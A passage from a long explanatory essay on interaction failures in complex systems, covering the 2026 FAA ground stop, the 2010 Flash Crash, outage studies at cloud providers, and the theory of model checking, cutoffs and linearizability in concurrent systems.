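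The hearings did not settle the matter. The "bad installation" is only a preliminary root cause, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). On 2 December Duffy told a Senate panel that L3Harris had misconfigured the device, creating a data loop, and had not monitored the network well enough. He also admitted that the government should have supervised the contractor better. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that his department then asked its Inspector General to investigate L3Harris, including possible misrepresentations about pre-installation testing. L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had failed to hand over test logs.

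Most of these accounts could be true together. The HPE device may have followed its configuration, the configuration may have included a feature that the old routers couldn't handle, and L3Harris may fairly call that an incompatibility. The underlying disagreement is about who should have prevented a device from flooding equipment too old to cope. If that was the installer's job, the failure was a configuration mistake. If a router's software should have limited the flood, the failure was a bug, and if no specification covered the case, it was a design flaw.

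Bedford's remark about three elements suggests why the argument is so hard to end. If the flood needed all three, removing any one would have prevented it, so each party can truthfully say that the flood would not have happened without the others. Formal measures of blame don't single out one party either. *Responsibility and Blame* (Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, 2004) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause alone. In an 11–0 vote, five voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a failure that needs three elements at once, *k* is 0 for each of them, so all three get the maximum of 1.

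The ground stop is a mixed case. The fibre line was faulty, and the technician went ahead despite signs of trouble. But a bad line at one remote site would normally disconnect only that site. The failure reached 17 centres because of how the new device and the old equipment affected each other.

Earlier FAA failures are easier to classify. The nationwide ground stop in January 2023 came after contract staff accidentally deleted files while trying to fix a database (Schaper, 2023). According to Falcon (2025), a five-hour ground stop at Dallas's two main airports in September 2025 happened because a phone company's data service failed several times and L3Harris had not made sure that the backups worked. An outage in 2009 delayed 820 flights, and the Inspector General traced it to a router that a technician had misconfigured.

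Even that fault was hard to find while it was happening. eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure*, which seems to describe the same outage, reports that engineers noticed trouble eight minutes after the router installation began and then took three hours to isolate it. They suspected the routers' software because routes seemed to be dropping out of all the main routers at once. The processors they sampled also looked normal.

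### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Financial exchanges record every order, so investigators of a market crash have much better evidence than the FAA had. They still disagree about the Flash Crash, in which US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* later that year. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 pm, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

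At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Within the previous 12 months, the company had made a sale at least as large using a mix of manual and automated trading that accounted for price and time as well as volume. Selling 75,000 contracts that way took more than five hours, while the new program took about 20 minutes.

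High-frequency traders, whose programs can trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. Together, these firms rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon began to sell.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the price falls about 3 percent |
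| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but buy only about 200 on balance |
| 2:45:28 | With offers to buy down to about $58 million, the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price starts to recover |

The program's rule set sales at 9 percent of trading volume, on the assumption that high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. But when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises without anyone wanting to keep them. Those 27,000 contracts alone required about 2,400 more sales under the rule, even though the fast traders had absorbed only 200.

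The fall then spread to individual shares, partly because many firms' trading programs had a safeguard that paused them when prices moved sharply, so that people could check what was happening. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together the pauses removed buyers from the market. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from the shares' values moments earlier.

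*The Flash Crash* (Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses the same E-mini records to compare traders' behaviour on 6 May with the three days before. The most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. They kept their holdings small and turned them over quickly, as they had on quiet days. This counts against a malfunction in their programs. Behaviour that was harmless with ordinary sellers in the market became harmful when one very large seller sold without regard to price.

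The fund's program doesn't explain the fall on its own, though some people would call it the faulty part because it sold without regard to price. That design was surely reckless in a thin market. But according to the regulators' figures, the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the price hit bottom, and it sold the other 40,000 under the same rule while the price was rising.

In 2015, US authorities charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead others. They said that on the day of the crash, his program kept up to about $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini market for over two hours, changing them more than 19,000 times so that hardly any were carried out. The orders made it look as if far more people wanted to sell. The CFTC said that he had contributed to the imbalance behind the crash. He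 pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the order book in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and blamed market conditions together with the way the fund sold. The timing fits their view reasonably well, because Sarao switched off his program at about 2:40 pm, just before the steepest fall. He had also used such methods on many other days without a crash, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the high-frequency traders had also behaved the same way on other days. His guilty plea for spoofing establishes that he broke the law, but not how much his orders contributed to the crash.

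### Attempts to count

The most direct attempt to count interaction failures is *Fail through the Cracks* by Lilia Tang, Chaitanya Bhandari and colleagues (2023). They looked for what they call cross-system interaction failures, in which independently developed systems disagree about something at the boundary between them, such as a data format. They excluded cases where one system stops and takes down others that depend on it. Of 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud services, 11 (20 percent) met their definition.

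The researchers also collected 120 such failures from the bug trackers of seven open-source systems that companies often run together. In 61 cases the mismatch was in the data the systems exchanged, in 39 it was in configuration or monitoring, and in 20 it was in the way one system directed another.

One of the cases involved Flink, which processes streams of data, and YARN, which allocates a cluster's computing capacity. Flink requests that capacity from YARN in slices called containers, and its programmers had assumed that YARN would deliver them almost at once. Delivery took longer for large jobs, and each new request then also repeated the requests still waiting. A job that needed a few hundred containers requested more than 4,000, although neither program was doing anything that its own tests would have flagged.

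Google described a slower failure of this kind after its outage of 14 December 2020, which locked people out of Gmail and YouTube for most of an hour. Google was moving its user-identity service to a new system for allocating storage, but part of the old system remained and reported the service's usage as zero. When a grace period expired, an automatic process cut the service's allowance to match, and the service could no longer save updates. The process acted correctly on the figures it received, because cutting an unused allowance is reasonable.

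Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports for metastable failures, which sustain themselves after the trigger has gone, and found 22 at 11 organisations. Such failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages at AWS over about a decade, or 27 percent, which gives another rough estimate of how often interaction is to blame.

We can't add the 20 percent to the 27 percent. A single outage can belong to both groups, and a retry storm inside one company's service would not count as a disagreement between independent systems. The samples are also small, so even if the incidents were a random sample of all outages, the 95 percent range would be about 12 to 32 percent for Tang's group and 11 to 52 percent for the AWS figure.

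Companies' internal records are more complete. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh et al., 2022) examined 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. Bugs in code or configuration caused about 40 percent of them. The other 60 percent came from infrastructure, deployment and the services that Teams depends on. That 60 percent includes servers that ran out of capacity and services that simply broke, so it doesn't show that most failures are interactions, although it is sometimes read that way. Some of the 40 percent, though, may be configurations that were wrong only in combination with something else.

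Any such table of causes depends on someone having picked one cause per incident. *AutoARTS* (Dogga et al., 2023) studied more than 2,000 incidents from over 450 services in Microsoft's cloud. It found that a single root cause could not capture all the contributing factors, and that engineers often labelled incidents inconsistently. It proposed recording every contributing factor instead. The record of an interaction failure would then include all its parts, but the percentages would add up to more than 100, and there would no longer be a single figure for the share due to interaction.

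### Power cuts, drones and ordinary bugs

Many of the largest outages of 2026 had causes that people have understood for decades. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems. In March, drones struck several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Another AWS outage, in the eastern United States, followed a cooling failure. Proofs about how programs interact would not have helped in either case.

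Other entries on the list are harder to classify than they look. In October, a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to a Google data centre in London, and services suffered for about six hours. Data centres have backup power for such failures, but Google said that the controller logic was misconfigured, because it did not check both the drop in voltage and the physical position of a circuit breaker. That misconfiguration helps to explain why the power stayed off after the cable failed.

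In February, a clean-up job at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses. It should have removed only unused blocks, but it treated an empty value as "all of them". Most engineers would call this an ordinary bug, but it was also a misunderstanding about what an empty value means, and Cloudflare's promised repairs included standardising the interfaces between its programs. Tang and colleagues would probably not have counted it, because one company wrote all the software involved.

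Microsoft attributed its worldwide outage in November to a recent server update, a bug that overwhelmed the servers, and an unrelated issue that had already reduced their capacity. These causes acted in combination, but one of them was an ordinary defect. Amazon's outage in October 2025 was similar. It began with a race condition, but it lasted as long as it did because of an error that a single program could have triggered alone.

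Often a faulty part and a faulty interaction are both to blame. Large services have spare machines and backup supplies so that one broken part doesn't stop them. When a broken part does cause a large outage, something else has usually gone wrong as well, and whoever compiles a list of outages decides which of the two to name as the cause.

### Bots that undo each other's work

Observers can also see harmful interaction where there is none. Wikipedia lets volunteers run bots, programs that make routine edits such as repairing links. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova, Ruth García-Gavilanes and colleagues examined ten years of edits in 13 language editions and counted reverts, edits that restore a page to an earlier version. On the English edition, each bot had reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with 3 times for humans reverting humans. They described these exchanges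 as sterile fights that could continue for years, even though every bot was meant to help, and news outlets reported a war between robots.

Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker replied later that year in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They reproduced the counts, then used the bots' edit comments and their own knowledge of how Wikipedia works to examine what the bots had been doing. They found that the great majority of the reverts were routine maintenance.

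A common kind of revert between Wikipedia bots involves redirects, pages that send readers to another page. Suppose page A redirects to B, and an editor renames B as C. A bot updates A so that it leads straight to C. A year later, another editor changes the name back, and a second bot points A at B again. This restores the earlier version of A exactly, so a program that looks for reverts records the second bot as undoing the first bot's work. But each bot was following an editor's name change, as Wikipedia's editors wanted.

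Geiger and Halfaker found that real conflicts between bots did occur but were rare. Their case is stronger because they checked what each revert was for, while the original count inferred conflict from a pattern of edits. The raw averages are also misleading because bots make far more edits than people do. Inferring conflict from patterns would also be a problem for an automated search for interaction failures in a data centre's logs. Components that repeatedly reverse each other's actions may be stuck in a loop or may be responding to changing conditions, and it is impossible to tell which from the log without a specification of what they were supposed to do.

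### Failures that nobody reports

Apart from the Microsoft studies, all of these counts of outages rest on reports that companies chose to publish. If interaction failures are more or less likely than others to produce a report, the counts will be wrong, and a simple formula shows by how much. Let *q* be the share of interaction failures among published reports and *p* their true share among all failures. If an interaction failure is *m* times as likely as another failure to get a public report, then

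*p*/(1 − *p*) = (1/*m*) × *q*/(1 − *q*)

With Tang and colleagues' figure of 20 percent, the right-hand fraction is 1/4. If interaction failures are three times as likely as other failures to be reported, their true share is about 8 percent. If they are a third as likely, it is about 43 percent. Nobody has measured *m*, and there are good reasons to expect errors in both directions.

Interaction failures make up a larger share of published reports than of all failures. Companies mostly publish reports about long, widespread outages. An interaction failure is more likely to cause one than a broken disk, which a spare replaces within seconds, because it tends to spread and to take a long time to diagnose. Engineers also enjoy explaining intricate failures, and researchers can recognise one only if the report is detailed enough.

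On the other hand, an operator who clears a deadlock by restarting a program may never learn that it was a deadlock. A report may name the trigger, such as a mistaken configuration, without explaining why the effects spread. When components belong to different companies, each may truthfully report that its own product worked, and their lawyers may prefer that they say no more. The accounts of the ground stop might have ended there if Congress had not held hearings. Many reports give no cause. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi et al., 2016) covers 597 outages at 32 internet services, and for more than half of them the public sources did not reveal the root cause.

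A complete set of records avoids this problem, though it can have others. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers had recorded while testing two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The errors that could endanger a spacecraft came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software would interact with the rest of the system. Very few of the 387 errors were coding mistakes confined to one module.

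However, Lutz's records came from when engineers were putting the modules together, after they had tested each one separately and removed many of its internal mistakes. The share of failures due to interaction always depends on how well people have dealt with faulty parts. If a service has 80 failures a year from faulty parts and 20 from interaction, and better parts cut the 80 to 40, the share due to interaction rises from 20 to 33 percent, although the interactions are no more dangerous than before.

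## Why does verification get so much harder as components are added?

Engineers can test components separately, so the work of finding faulty ones grows roughly in proportion to their number. Checking how the components behave together takes far more work. If a component has 10 states, two such components have 10 × 10 = 100 joint states, because each can be in any of its states regardless of the other's. Ten components have 10¹⁰, or ten billion. At 100 bytes each, a list of those states would fill a terabyte of memory. A thousand components have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states, far more than the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Engineers call this exponential growth "state explosion". Many of the joint states may be unreachable, but a model checker usually has to explore the system to determine which.

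Messages in transit add more states. If two components exchange four kinds of message, and up to ten messages can wait in each direction, then each direction has 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,101 possible contents. Together, the two directions have almost two trillion combinations, each of which can occur with any of the components' 100 joint states.

Verification gets harder because the graph of joint states grows so quickly as components are added. For *k* components with a total size of *n*, exploring it can take about *n*ᵏ steps. The work for each state is manageable, since Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave an early model-checking method whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the specification and the size of the graph.

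A better algorithm for *k* components with *n* states each might keep *k* out of the exponent of *n*, for example by taking 2ᵏ × *n*² steps. Ten components with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ joint states, but such an algorithm would need only about 10⁹ steps, which a computer can do in seconds. Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen looked for such algorithms for a wide range of model-checking problems in *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking* (2005). They found that very probably none exists, even for deciding whether the components can reach a given joint state.

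### Simple parts that form a computer

No clever method is likely to work in every case, because simple components can act together as a computer. A question belongs to the class PSPACE if a computer can answer it, however long that takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It is PSPACE-complete if one can also efficiently translate every other question in the class into it. Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that deciding whether a set of finite-state machines (components with a fixed number of states) all accept some common input is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether communicating finite-state machines can reach a given joint state is also PSPACE-complete.

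The question is in PSPACE because following a run takes little memory. A joint state of a thousand 10-state components can be written as a thousand digits. A program that guesses each next step needs to store only the current state and the number of steps so far, which also fits in about a thousand digits. A standard theorem shows that a systematic search can do the same job without guessing, using at most roughly the square of that memory, though it may take astronomically long.

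*Reachability in Cooperating Systems with Architectural Constraints is PSPACE-Complete* (Majster-Cederbaum and Semmelrock, 2013) shows that the question is as hard as any in PSPACE by simulating a Turing machine with interacting components. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a strip of memory cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. Each cell becomes a component whose state records the symbol in the cell and, if the head is there, the machine's control state. When the head moves, two neighbouring components interact to pass the control state along. For a machine with 20 control states and two symbols, each component needs only (20 + 1) × 2 = 42 states.

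The components can then reach a joint state containing "yes" exactly when the machine answers yes. A fast method for checking every such line of components would answer every question in PSPACE quickly. Checking is this hard even though each component interacts only with its two neighbours. Majster-Cederbaum and Semmelrock prove the same for a star, in which every component interacts only with a central one, as clients do with the server of a booking system.

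### Queues that can grow without limit

Finite-state machines become harder to check when they communicate through queues. *On Communicating Finite-State Machines* (Brand and Zafiropulo, 1983) gives an example of a user and a server with three states each. The user sends a request and waits until the server reports that it has finished. If the idle server detects a fault in itself, it sends an alarm and waits for an acknowledgement. If the request and the alarm cross in transit, neither machine in the original design has an instruction for the message it receives. If a designer tells each machine to accept the message and stay in its current state, they wait for each other forever.

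At most one message is in transit in each direction here, so a checker has at most 81 combinations of states and messages to examine. Without a limit on queue length, the number of combinations is infinite. Brand and Zafiropulo report that no program can decide in every case whether such a system can deadlock or whether a given message can arrive in a given state.

The proof uses a queue as the memory of a Turing machine. *Concurrency Theory* (2018), a set of lecture notes, describes a version with two components. The first sends the contents of the machine's memory to the second, one cell per message, and the second sends every message straight back. The first component keeps track of three neighbouring cells at a time. It makes the change the machine would make when the head's cell arrives, and forwards every other message unchanged. Each trip of the memory round the loop carries out one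 step of the computation. Special messages mark the two ends of the memory, and the first component can insert new cells there, so the memory never runs out.

Deciding whether the first component can reach its "stop" state therefore means deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that ran the first on the second's own code and then did the opposite of what the first predicted.

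According to Herbreteau and Sutre's *Decidable Topologies for Communicating Systems*, reachability is decidable for all systems with a given pattern of unlimited queues exactly when the queues form no loop, even if their direction is ignored. Two queues between the same pair of components count as a loop.

Real queues hold a limited number of messages, so a real system has a finite number of states and the undecidability theorem does not strictly apply to it. But Brand and Zafiropulo point out that the limit may be too large to be of practical use. They also describe an early compromise in which a checker examines only the states with at most *h* messages in each queue, so it can miss faults that appear only with longer queues.

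### Every number of components at once

Designers often want a program to work however many copies of it run together. A model checker can in principle check any one number of copies, but it can't check every number in turn. As *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) recounts, Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no general method can verify a design for every number of components, even when each component is a finite-state machine.

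*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) uses a short argument of this kind. For any program, it constructs a family of systems in which the system of size *n* runs the program for *n* steps and then interrupts it. The specification forbids the program from halting on its own. Running the program for *n* steps is enough to check the system of size *n*. But all sizes are safe only if the program never halts, so a method that could verify any such family as a whole would solve the halting problem.

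The remaining task is to make *n* small components run a program for *n* steps. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, describes the usual way. The program uses just two counters, and it can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or check whether it is zero. Such a program can carry out any computation, though very slowly. One component acts as the controller, and *n* others store the counters. If the first counter is 3, three components are in a state meaning "first counter", and unused components stay in reserve. Each step adds at most one, so *n* storage components are enough for *n* steps.

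Suppose the program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and raises an alarm if it finds one. No network ever raises the alarm, and a computer can confirm this for a network of any particular size. Confirming it for every size amounts to proving the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

Researchers are still working out which designs allow this construction. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) proves that verification is undecidable for processes that share counters, unless one restricts what the processes can do. *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) shows that one problem is undecidable for algorithms that proceed in rounds, but reduces several others to checking simpler systems with a fixed number of counters.

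### Searching fewer states

Checkers can often avoid most of the search. The museum's two door programs have 20 interleavings, but "add one" changes only a private copy, so its timing doesn't matter. If we ignore it, each program has a read and a write, which gives 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 orders. In four of these, both programs read before either writes. Swapping the two reads has no effect, so these four reduce to two, which differ only in which program writes last. In the other two orders, one program finishes before the other starts, so four orders are left to check.

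The programs are also identical, so swapping the names A and B turns two of the remaining orders into the other two. A checker therefore has to examine only two cases. If one program finishes before the other starts, the counter goes from 50 to 52. If both read first, it stops at 51. Ignoring the order of steps that don't affect each other is called partial-order reduction, and treating identical components as interchangeable is called symmetry reduction. Both techniques save much more work in larger systems, since ten doors would have about 4 × 10²⁴ interleavings.

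When components are interchangeable, a checker can record how many are in each state instead of which ones. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction* (Eichler, Jacobs and Weil-Kennedy, 2024) describes a method that records only whether each state is empty or occupied. For several kinds of system, this is enough to answer many questions exactly, for any number of components. The table gives the number of cases for components with 10 states each.

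| Components | All joint states | Number in each state | Empty or occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 92,378 | 1,023 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | About 3 × 10²¹ | 1,023 |

Symbolic methods describe large sets of states without listing them. For example, a system of 1,000 devices that are each on or off has 2⁹⁹⁹ states in which an even number are on. A program can check whether a state is one of them by going through the devices in order and tracking only whether the count so far is even. A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores such a test as a graph, which here needs about two nodes per device. Researchers who used BDDs to check a model of a Boeing aircraft's electrical power system found that the size of the diagrams mattered more than the number of states.

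*The size of BDDs and other data structures in temporal logics model checking* proves that no data structure for storing sets of states can stay reasonably small for every model and specification if it must also allow a quick test of whether a state belongs to the set. A better diagram may therefore help with particular systems, but it will not remove the problem.

Bounded model checking limits the length of the runs instead. The checker translates "is there a run of at most *k* steps that breaks this property?" into a logical formula and gives it to a solver. The bug an engineer found in 2017 while working on Microsoft Azure's DNS system took 12 steps to trigger, so a bound of 12 on a suitable model would have exposed it, but a bound of 11 would have missed it. Engineers seldom know in advance what bound is enough.

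A checker can handle much larger systems when their structure is regular. In the 1990s, researchers checked 10²⁰ dining philosophers for deadlock by compressing the system in stages. The checker joins a short row of philosophers and replaces it with a smaller component that behaves the same as the row at both ends. It then joins copies of that component and compresses again. If each stage joins ten copies, 20 stages are enough for 10²⁰ philosophers.

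Tools do less well on systems that don't have such a regular pattern, but they still handle many. In the 2019 RERS Challenge, a contest for verification tools, Frédéric Lang and Franco Mazzanti used the CADP toolbox to correctly evaluate all 360 formulas about parallel systems. In 2020, with Wendelin Serwe, they solved 88 percent of one set of 90 problems and answered "don't know" to 11. Judging a tool by the largest number of states it has handled is therefore misleading, because ten thousand similar components may be easier to check than twenty different ones.

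### When a few copies settle every size

For some designs, checking a small number of copies, called a cutoff, is enough to prove that every size works. One example is a ring of identical components that pass a token around, where only the component holding the token may act. If the token carries no information, a component can detect when it arrives but not how many others have held it. A component therefore goes through the same sequence of events in a ring of two as in a ring of a thousand, passing the token on and later getting it back.

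E. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi turned this idea into a theorem. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) gives the cutoff as 2 for properties of a single component in such a ring. Bloem and colleagues report that the cutoff goes up to 5 for other properties that Emerson and Namjoshi studied, whatever program the components run.

The cutoff can also depend on the size of the program. If a component with *Q* states can take certain steps only when at least one other component is in a particular state, checking *Q* + 2 copies is enough. If those steps instead require all the other components to be in permitted states, checking 2*Q* + 1 copies is enough, under some restrictions. For a component with 10 states, that means 12 copies in the first case and 21 in the second. Verification is undecidable in general for designs that mix both kinds of condition.

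In one sense, a cutoff always exists. If a design fails at some size, checking every size up to the smallest one that fails will reveal the failure. If it never fails, any cutoff will do. But no general method can calculate the cutoff, because such a method would solve the problem that Apt and Kozen proved unsolvable. The cutoff may also be large. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) gives a small design in which no component can reach a certain state unless there are at least 16 of them, so checking up to 15 copies would not reveal that the state can be reached. For some systems in which one component can signal all the others at once, the cutoff grows so fast with the size of the program that it is useless in practice.

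Checking a few sizes without a proven cutoff is therefore risky. BAD GADGET, the ring of three networks that never settle on their routes, can be extended to more networks. The ring has no stable arrangement when the number of networks is odd, but has two when it is even. An engineer who checked only rings of four, six and eight would wrongly conclude that a stable arrangement always exists.

*Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (Horn and Sangnier, 2020) studies components that interact in pairs and asks whether they can always all finish once there are enough of them. A program can decide this, but if one component has a special role as leader, the time needed can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. If there is no leader and either partner can start an interaction, the problem is in NP, so a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer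 is yes.

They also point out that leaving the number of components open sometimes makes verification easier. For one kind of shared-memory system, checking liveness is PSPACE-complete when the number of components is fixed but in NP when it is open. With an open number, a checker looking for a faulty run can add as many copies of a component as the run needs, instead of working out whether a fixed number could produce it.

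### Can such systems only be run?

A stronger claim is that nobody can predict what large networks will do without running them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can reach its outcome faster than going through its steps. Bedau's similar idea of weak emergence covers features that one can derive only by simulation. If the joint behaviour of components is irreducible, verification may seem hopeless.

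Even a system with only two components can be hard to predict. *Natural Algorithms and Influence Systems* (Chazelle, 2012) studies systems in which agents such as birds or ants repeatedly choose whom to respond to and then move. In one example, two agents stand on a line on opposite sides of zero. At each step, the agent farther from zero moves to the midpoint between them. If one starts at 1 and the other at −0.5, the first moves to 0.25, then the second moves to −0.125. From other starting points, the order in which they move can look random. Predicting which agent will move at step 50 requires knowing the starting position to about 15 decimal places.

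But the distance between the agents halves at every step. After 50 steps it is the original distance divided by 2⁵⁰, regardless of which agent moved at each step. They also stay on opposite sides of zero, because the agent that moves to the midpoint is always the one on the same side of zero as the midpoint. A third agent stays at 1, and a fourth moves halfway towards the first or the third, depending on which of the first two has just moved. The fourth agent's path is chaotic, but if it starts between −1 and 1 it can never leave that range, so a safety property requiring it to stay there would take one line to prove.

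Some facts about the R pentomino in the Game of Life are also easy to prove, even though its growth has to be simulated. A dead cell comes to life only if it has living neighbours, so the pattern spreads by at most one cell per tick and can't reach a cell 1,000 places away in fewer than 1,000 ticks.

*Intrinsic Simulations and Universality in Automata Networks* (2022) describes a family of networks of simple machines for which predicting a component's state is PSPACE-complete, while predicting whether the state will change is easy. The construction adds to each network a second, independent network that keeps changing, so the answer to nearly every question about change is "yes". Predicting the original network's behavior remains as hard as before.

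A proof can sometimes settle a question that simulation cannot. Chazelle proved that in a standard model of bird flocking, in which each bird adjusts its velocity to match its neighbours', the birds always end up in flocks that fly at constant speed and never meet again. The time before the flocks stop merging can be as large as a tower of powers of 2 whose height grows with the logarithm of the number of birds. A tower of five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits. No computer could run the model that long, but the proof covers every starting arrangement. Chazelle argues that understanding such systems requires a theory as well as computers.

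Another of his results concerns agents that never move outside the region spanned by the neighbours they respond to. Such systems can be chaotic and can carry out any computation, but after a tiny random change to the thresholds at which agents switch neighbours, the system almost certainly settles into a repeating cycle. This result is less useful for software, because programs that exchange messages and locks don't average their neighbours' positions, and engineers build digital equipment so that small disturbances have no effect. A repeating cycle may also be unsafe, as in BAD GADGET, which cycles through six states forever.

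The irreducibility claim still holds for some questions. An operator who wants to predict the exact state of a network next Tuesday may have no faster method than running it, and would also need to know the timing of every message. Checking a specification rarely requires such a prediction. Most specifications say that some state is impossible or that some event always happens eventually, and it can be possible to check this quickly even when there is no shortcut for predicting individual runs.

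### From the worst case to a given design

An undecidability theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every design, but it does not show that any particular design is impossible to verify. Apt and Kozen's theorem is compatible with the museum proof, which shows in a few lines that the counter never exceeds the number of programs that have finished, however many doors there are.

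Automatic tools can also succeed on problems that are undecidable in general. *Abduction of trap invariants in parameterized systems* (2021) describes a method that finds invariants for any number of processes and then checks whether they are strong enough to prove a safety property. No program can complete that check in every case, but existing theorem provers completed it for a collection of non-trivial examples, sometimes with a few invariants that a person can read. The researchers chose the examples, so we can't infer from these results how often the method would work on large commercial systems.

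The difficulty of verifying a network seems to depend on how well its components can serve as memory for one another, and all the hardness proofs above rely on this. The line of components stores a computer's memory, the queue stores it in transit, and the extra copies store the counters. Verification can become easier when that memory is less reliable. Bloem and colleagues report that some questions about radio networks are undecidable if every message arrives, but decidable if any message can get lost, because the network can no longer count reliably.

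Useful features can make verification harder. If the token in a ring carries a value that components can change, verifying the ring for every size is undecidable in general, even if the token travels in only one direction. Kleppmann's fix for expired locks attaches a number to each lock, which makes the system safer but may put it outside the classes for which a small cutoff is known. Such a system may still be verifiable. The argument that comparing plan numbers would have protected DynamoDB's address holds for any number of Enactors, but someone has to notice that the number of the plan in force can only go up.

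## Which guarantees survive when components are combined?

Checking components one at a time avoids state explosion, but it is enough only for compositional properties, which survive when components are combined. The easiest case is a guarantee that holds whatever inputs a component receives. If a traffic-light controller never shows green in both directions, whatever its inputs, connecting it to other equipment can't change that, because the other equipment only supplies inputs. Most useful guarantees depend on how a component's surroundings behave or concern several components at once, so each needs its own proof or counterexample.

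### Operations that seem to happen at one instant

Programs usually share data through objects such as counters, queues and locks, and their operations on these objects may overlap in time. Herlihy and Wing, in *Axioms for Concurrent Objects*, call an object linearizable if every operation on it seems to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. The results must match those of an object that handles the operations one at a time, in the order of those instants. Suppose one program adds x to an empty, linearizable first-in, first-out queue and finishes before another program starts adding y. The next removal must then return x. If the two additions overlap, either item may come out first.

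Herlihy and Wing proved that a system is linearizable whenever each of its objects is. In any run of such a system, each operation appears to happen at one instant between its start and its end. Listing all the operations by their instants on one clock gives a valid one-at-a-time order for the whole system. The operations on each object keep their order, so their results are still right, and an operation that ended before another began still comes first because its instant is earlier. Herlihy and Wing's own proof doesn't use a clock. They combine the orders for the separate objects and programs, and show that a cycle among them would require some operation to finish before itself.

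Engineers can build and verify linearizable objects independently. *Linearizability* (Sela, Herlihy and Petrank, 2021) describes linearizability as the de facto standard for shared objects. It also points out that the original published definition is missing a prime mark, a typo that affects how the definition applies to operations that have started but not finished.

Databases often aim for a different guarantee, serializability. A transaction is a group of operations that belong together, such as the two halves of a bank transfer. A run is serializable if its results match those of running the transactions one at a time in some order. Herlihy and Wing show that a run can be serializable at each component but not as a whole. Their example uses two queues, p and q, which start empty.

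| Step | Transaction | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Adds x to p |
| 2 | B | Adds y to q |
| 3 | A | Adds x to q |
| 4 | B | Adds y to p |
| 5 | A | Removes y from p |
| 6 | B | Removes x from q |

In queue p, A added x but then removed y, so y must have been in front. That fits an order in which B runs before A. In queue q, B removed x, which fits an order in which A runs before B. Each queue's record is therefore serializable on its own, but no single order of A and B fits both.

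Checking either queue alone for linearizability would have revealed the fault. In p, for example, x was added before y, yet y came out first. Serializability ignores when the operations took place, so two objects can each behave correctly for opposite orders of the same transactions. Herlihy and Wing explain that preventing this requires either a central scheduler or compatible scheduling protocols for all the objects.

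Linearizability is preserved when components are combined, but it may not be enough to make a program correct. If the museum's counter has linearizable "read" and "write" operations but no single "add one" operation, the door programs can still undercount visitors. The seat-reservation deadlock can also still occur with linearizable locks.

### Secrets that leak only from the combination

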